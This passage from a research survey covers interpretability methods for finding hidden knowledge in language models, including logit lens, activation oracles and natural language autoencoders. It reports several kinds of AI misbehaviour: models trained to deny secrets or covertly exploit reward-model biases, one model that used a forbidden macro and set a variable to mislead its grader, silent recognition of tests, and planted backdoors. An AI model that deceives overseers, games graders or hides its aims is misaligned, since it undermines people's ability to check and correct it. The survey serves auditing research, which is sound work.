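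In the database design, training does not reward the model for predicting the facts that it looks up, so it is under little pressure to store them in its weights. Deleting an entry from the database then removes the fact, except for whatever the model has learned about it from other text, and avoids the difficulties of unlearning.

A store can be separate from a model's reasoning and still depend on language. Engram looks up entries by token sequence, so the English and Korean names of a city lead to different entries, and the model has to learn what they have in common. The database model can reach a fact only by writing a query, which makes its knowledge removable but means that using it always requires words. Of the three designs, memory layers are best suited to storing facts in a language-neutral form, because two languages can reach the same entry if they produce similar hidden states.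 Whether the hidden states are similar would depend on training, as it does in an ordinary model.

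## Tests on models whose hidden knowledge is known

Deeb and Roger could show that unlearning had left facts in a model's weights because they knew which facts had been there before. Researchers don't know this about an ordinary model. If a method finds no trace of a fact, they can't tell whether the fact is absent or the method missed it, so they can't count the misses. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, knew who had written each book in their questions, but not whether the model contained that information. One solution is to train a model to use a fact without stating it, so that researchers know what a method should find.

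### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained open models to keep three kinds of secret. One version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in its training data, so the model had to infer it from other hints. Another version treats every user as a woman and learned in training to recommend 18 mg of iron a day. A third treats every user as a man and learned to recommend 8 mg. Both deny knowing the user's gender. A Llama 3.3 70B model follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without revealing its content. That secret is in the prompt, so only the Gemma models' secrets are parametric knowledge.

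The trained models had evidently learned the secret, since they did about as well on tasks that required it as the original models did when the experimenters told them the secret.

A smaller model then acted as auditor and guessed the secret from one question, one reply and the output of one method. Some questions were ordinary, such as a request for a hint, and others were direct demands for the secret.

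Several methods read the hidden states. The logit lens produced a list of words, and so did a simpler method that found the tokens whose input vectors were closest to the hidden state. The experimenters also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few features, and gave the auditor short descriptions of the most distinctive features. Two methods worked best among those that needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the experimenters began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. In the other, they had the model write the user's next message, in case training had taught only the assistant character to keep the secret.

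Each cell gives the auditor's score on ordinary questions, then on direct demands.

| Given to the auditor | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 42.1 / 1.1 | 51.8 / 50.5 | 23.7 / 13.4 |
| Logit lens words | 84.0 / 4.1 | 68.2 / 66.2 | 18.5 / 21.4 |
| Words nearest the hidden state | 85.1 / 2.8 | 55.7 / 57.9 | 48.8 / 52.2 |
| Feature descriptions | 62.4 / 1.4 | 85.4 / 87.0 | 19.9 / 26.3 |
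| A reply begun for the model | – / 4.3 | – / 95.5 | – / 95.9 |
| The user's next message | – / 7.2 | – / 97.7 | – / 96.8 |

The scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses (for gender, chance is 50%). The score for the instruction is GPT-4's rating of how close the best of five guesses came to it.

On ordinary questions, the logit lens doubled the auditor's success with the secret word. When the experimenters took the same readings from the original Gemma, which had never learned the secret, success fell to 19.4% because irrelevant words misled the auditor. So the useful signal came from what training had added. No internal method was best for all three secrets. Feature descriptions worked best for gender and worst for the secret word, so someone who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which method to trust.

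The text-only methods did better still on gender and the encoded instruction. No method worked well for the secret word when the prompts demanded it directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without activating the word, so the hidden states often don't contain it, even though it is still in the weights. In an ordinary model, where researchers don't know beforehand what the model knows, this result would look the same as if the model had never learned the word.

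Starting the reply for the model also worked poorly here, apparently because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results considerably, so the model's knowledge was not confined to the English word it had learned to avoid.

### J-lens readings of planted aims

A model's goal can also be hidden. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes J-lens readings from two models trained to misbehave. One exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and its readout included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readout included "secretly" and "trick". Dehaene and colleagues quote a case in which a sign of deceptive intent appeared just as the model began to respond. The prompt gave no hint of that intent, so the J-lens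 can't have been repeating the prompt.

Words like these point to a planted aim only if they don't also appear in an unmodified model on the same prompts, because sinister words turn up in ordinary models too. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 read fabricated search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which describe the model's situation rather than its own plans. A readout of "trick" is also ambiguous, because the model could be playing a trick or have noticed one.

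An intervention gives better evidence. In some safety tests, the J-lens showed words such as "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Removing the corresponding representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. This shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour, but not what they stood for.

### Decoders that write sentences

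Researchers have trained language models to describe hidden states in ordinary English, because a sentence can show the difference between playing a trick and noticing one, which a list of words can't.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's hidden states. An oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. The experimenter replaces some of the words in the oracle's prompt with hidden states, then asks a question about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the usual training data: conversations with questions about them, simple classification tasks, and a task that involves predicting the text before or after the hidden states. In one demonstration, a model had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the game and the word.

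An oracle's failure to report something is weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state contains from what an oracle can put into words, and argues that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns a hidden state $h$ into a short description $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover $h$ from the description alone. Training makes the average error small:

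$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude-written summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

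They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state, so a system that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models. Translating the descriptions into French hardly lowered the score, so the verbaliser's choice of English words did not contain a hidden code.

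The descriptions contain many false claims about the text, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. For example, after a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, and nobody has an equivalent score for claims about the model's internal processing.

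A model trained to have a hidden aim provides a partial test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting biases in reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

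That is a real improvement on a hard task, though the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLAs mainly helped the agents connect the odd behaviours they had found to reward-model bias, and didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A decoder is a language model, so what it writes could come from its own weights. This objection applies especially to the Haiku test, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the planted aim. The text used to train the NLA never mentioned the Oxford study, but the copied weights already contained information about it.

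The hidden states seem to have contributed something, because the output of NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but did not mention reward models. If the idea of reward models had come entirely from the decoder's weights, it might have appeared at both layers, assuming that the NLAs for both layers started from the same model. A cleaner test would be to give the same verbaliser hidden states from a Haiku without the planted aim and check whether its output still mentioned the study.

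A decoder could also just be repeating the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposed a control in which a model is given the original text instead of the hidden states and asked the same question. For some tasks in earlier research, the hidden states added nothing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a version of the problem that is harder to rule out, in which a decoder reconstructs the text from the hidden states and then answers from its reconstruction. Planted secrets help here because the secret word is not in the prompt, but the auditor still guessed it from the model's hints alone 42.1% of the time.

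In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the more general objection that successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify a hidden state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does. To use an invented analogy, "the house with the red door" could lead a visitor to the right address without revealing anything about who lives there.

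Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply, because they used edited descriptions to steer the model. In one experiment, the prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also contained a rule that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the hidden state, which is evidence that it uses the state when choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that it could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

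### Unspoken knowledge that nobody planted

The same methods have found apparent secrets in models that nobody trained to keep secrets. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a case in which the model used a forbidden macro and then set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead the task's grader, but none of that reasoning appeared in the model's output.

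Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They described in words the hidden states at 50 random tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations on its website. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was being tested, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

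Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way to confirm whether the model suspected a test. Šekrst and Geld add that an internal state that only registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have produced the same pattern. The method also missed some cases in which the model openly stated its suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model said it suspected a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long response.

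Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, against known answers in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave it blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model answered more accurately from natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself.

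A decoder that only copied the text should not have produced this advantage, but one that partly reconstructed the text and then described its style might have, since it was trained extensively to describe texts. These attributes are also inferences from the prompt rather than facts stored in the weights, so the result is closer to an unspoken judgement than to parametric knowledge.

The NLA's scores for the period of a book improved early in training and then declined, even though its reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a description can become better at identifying a hidden state while revealing less of what the researcher wants to know.

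### How far planted secrets generalise

Planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues at first trained the Gemma models only on data related to the secrets, and the internal methods did unrealistically well because this training had biased the models' hidden states towards the secret in general. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the scores in the table come from those models. They still warn that secrets which arise over long, varied training may be more spread out. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how the model was trained.

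*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three activation-based tools help a predictor judge if editing a feature of a prompt would change a model's ordinary behaviour. None improved on reading the transcript alone, although tools of the same kinds had clearly helped in audits of narrowly fine-tuned models. NLA descriptions often mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they presented one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases. Success on planted behaviours is therefore a poor guide to how the tools perform elsewhere. The result doesn't show that they would miss ordinary knowledge, because predicting the effect of an edit is different from finding a fact.

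The secrets also favour methods that search for words, because "gold" is a single token and the user's gender is a choice between two words. The logit lens did worse with encoded instructions, which take several words to express. The text-only methods recovered the gender in over 95% of attempts, so the model could easily put into words what it had learned to withhold, and this knowledge was not separate from its capacity for language.

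Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a more useful test case, a model with a planted backdoor that makes it misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it. By planting such knowledge, researchers could measure how often each decoder misses something that the model uses but cannot describe.
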